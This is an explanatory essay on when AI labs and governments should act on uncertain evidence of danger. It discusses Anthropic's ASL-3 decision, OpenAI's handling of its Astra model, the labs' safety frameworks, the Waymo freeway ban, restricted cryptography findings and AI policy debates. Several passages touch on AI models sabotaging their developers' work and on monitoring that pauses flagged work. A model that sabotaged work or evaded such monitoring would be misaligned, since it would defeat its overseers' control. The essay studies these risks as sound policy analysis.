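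Tests also take time, and the danger may be real in the meantime. If the costs and possible damage in this example are spread evenly over a year, a month of safeguards costs about $170,000, while a month without them causes about $320,000 of damage on average. The company should therefore use the safeguards throughout a month-long test and remove them if the result is negative.

This works only for reversible measures. A company can delay a release and go ahead later, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once people have downloaded them. Temporary restrictions can also become permanent if nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting them, so it helps to decide in advance what result would end them.

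### Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, against people using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but had begun preparing them because later models might.

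Because Opus 4 did better on tests, Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model could have the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous level. The company had to show that the model was safe enough without stronger safeguards, so thin evidence led it to add them.

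The decision fits the threshold rule well. The possible loss was enormous, while the new filters targeted a narrow range of weapons-related material and needed only moderate extra computing power. The filters might block some legitimate questions, but Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

"Cannot rule out" is still a vague trigger. It could describe a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and a very cautious person could apply it to almost any risk. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

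### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches a preset score on automated tests may have reached one of these levels, and the company's safety advisers can then request deeper tests, such as attacks by experts. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

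On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had a level of cyber capability it classed as Critical. One definition of that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The announcement followed a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and expanded its monitoring.

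OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further measures, some of which also responded to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. Monitoring increased the computation needed to run the models it covered by roughly 20%. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

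By 1 September, more tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the Critical threshold. While it was unsure, the company had used temporary measures and gathered the evidence it needed for a firmer decision. Some precautions also reduced safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

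OpenAI's response was milder than its framework might suggest. For a Critical model, the framework required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still rewriting it, and some Astra training was continuing under the stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed the capability and that those controls were the safeguards. But it would then be deciding what its trigger means after a model has set it off, when it has a stake in the answer.

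### What the 2026 frameworks require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses early-warning tests with "alert thresholds" set below critical capability levels to leave a safety buffer. When a model reaches one, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and help write a response plan. If they find the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but repeatedly raising the threshold would use up the buffer.

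Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

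Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in some situations, such as when it can't yet make the strong argument and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A company rarely has clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, so this commitment may seldom apply. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic *determines* that it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible major cause. This is a more demanding trigger than being unable to rule something out. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is too uncertain to establish a doubling or to rule one out. (METR measured clearly defined tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capability and uses a stricter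 baseline.)

The table compares the evidence that leads each company to take a first step.

| Company | Early trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold | Start work on safeguards before a formal finding |
| Google | A model reaches an alert threshold | Assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response |
| Anthropic | An internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days |

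All three first steps are a small burden compared with stopping development, so it makes sense to take them on weak evidence. The companies have much more freedom to decide when the evidence is strong enough for more burdensome measures.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

Governments also have to act on a few vivid cases. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had recently entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

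Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A few incidents without injuries seem like very little evidence compared with that many miles.

But most of Waymo's safety record comes from driving outside freeway construction closures. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and most freeway miles don't pass through a closure. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and a car met a closure once every 10,000 freeway miles, the record would include only 2,700 closures. A count of injury crashes also leaves out every car that drove into a closure without hitting anyone.

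Three cars in one closure probably made the same mistake for the same reason, so they may be closer to one failure than to three. But an error in shared software can recur throughout a fleet until the company fixes it. The DMV's stronger evidence was that cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had taken corrective action. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California.

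The ban is also narrow and reversible. It doesn't affect Waymo's service on city streets and will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). But some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage also holds on freeways, a few of them will be hurt in crashes that the driverless cars would have avoided. The DMV has to weigh those injuries against the danger to road workers. The 270 million miles are a weak argument against this restriction, although they would be a powerful argument against banning the cars everywhere.

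### Cryptography findings that outsiders can't check

A demonstration in December 2026 was itself potentially dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and had told the US government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

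A small chance that the details of a demonstration would help an attacker can justify keeping them secret for a while, especially since a company can publish them later but can't take them back. Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts, though. Other researchers or hostile governments may find the same weaknesses, and the people who maintain vulnerable systems can't repair flaws they don't know about.

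The National Security Agency had asked both companies to take the more drastic step of pausing their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised, but the joint statement announced no pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Her argument is weaker if others are years behind, because a pause would then give defenders more time.

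The restrictions also make it hard for outsiders to know how far to change their beliefs. Anyone could run the checks on the Riemann proof, but here the public has to rely on the companies' description and on signs such as the agency's reported request. That request suggests that the agency's experts took the findings seriously, but outsiders can't tell from it how serious the weaknesses are. Independent cryptographers could examine the details in confidence and publish only their assessment of the severity.

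### The disappointment over GPT-5

A demonstration can also make people too relaxed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed, and some people in policy took the launch as a sign that AI progress was slowing. The newsletter Transformer warned that the launch might give officials such as David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, a false sense of security.

The GPT-5 launch was some evidence of a slowdown in AI progress. If a disappointing release is twice as likely when progress is slowing as when it isn't, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a slowdown should have raised that to only 33%. The launch was particularly weak evidence that larger training runs had stopped improving models, because GPT-5 had used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor.

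The threshold rule also applies to reassuring news. Suppose an official thought there was a 10% chance that models would soon be able to help with a serious attack, and the launch halved the odds. The probability would fall to 5.3%, still well above a threshold of 2%, so the official should have kept the same precautions.

AI systems went on to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics within about fifteen months. Some people who suspected a slowdown may still have reasoned well, since unlikely things happen. But governments that relax after each dull release and panic after each impressive one will show the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin's test detects, and neither companies nor safety agencies can plan around such swings. A government could instead review its rules on fixed dates, using a series of measurements, and take emergency action only on results it has listed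 in advance.

### Demonstrations as a way to persuade

People who want governments to take AI risks seriously disagree about whether demonstrations help. Supporters point out that ChatGPT did more than years of abstract argument to convince the public that AI was advancing. The organisation CivAI now builds interactive demonstrations of threats such as deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages. Officials can try these and learn firsthand that a program can, for example, imitate a colleague's voice.

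Demonstrations also impose some discipline on people who warn of dangers. If politicians rewarded warnings without evidence, anyone could gain influence by inventing a danger, and true warnings would have no advantage over false ones.

Sceptics of this approach reply that many demonstrations can't change the minds of their intended audience. Someone who understands how AI systems work may not be surprised to see a model pursue a goal it was given. A viewer who fully expected the result is right not to change their mind, but almost any behaviour can seem obvious afterwards. Asking viewers to write down a prediction before they see the result would show who had expected it.

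A demonstration can also address the wrong disagreement. Some people doubt AI will become very capable, others think very capable systems will be well-behaved, and others trust companies and governments to stop a dangerous system in time. A model that writes a working cyberattack provides evidence against the first view but almost none against the third. Short of a real disaster, the best evidence about the third view is how institutions behave, such as whether OpenAI followed its own framework when Astra reached a critical level.

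Demonstrations can also backfire. If researchers instruct a model to behave badly and then present the result as alarming, viewers who learn about the instruction may distrust the next warning, even if it is sound. Officials who have learned to judge danger by how impressed they feel will also be reassured by a dull release, as some were by GPT-5. A demonstration is therefore most useful when it tests a claim that the audience disputes and comes with an honest account of how the researchers produced it.

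### Whether to wait for more evidence

The same disagreement appears in the debate over "evidence-based" AI policy. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding and systematic analysis, rather than hype, should inform the rules, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. A rule written after one alarming transcript could burden thousands of developers without addressing more common dangers.

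*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It compares current debates with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped companies delay regulation. It recommends that governments start with rules that help people discover and study the risks, such as requirements to report incidents and let outsiders assess models.

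The two positions are closer than their titles imply, because both favour policies that produce evidence. They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. The companies that would face regulation hold much of the relevant evidence. If they don't have to report incidents, they might report none whether their models are safe or not, so the absence of reports has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A government that waits for evidence could then wait indefinitely.

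The threshold rule suggests using different standards for different measures. Incident reports and outside tests are fairly small burdens and can prevent serious overreaction or underreaction, so a modest probability of danger is enough to justify them. Banning a type of model or stopping a large training run is a far greater burden, so justifying it takes either stronger evidence or a much larger possible loss.

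Critics of early regulation can fairly object that reporting rules take up staff time and are hardest on small companies, and that officials may keep them long after they stop being useful. A government could reduce these problems by exempting small developers and giving each rule an expiry date, so that legislators have to review what the reports showed before renewing it.
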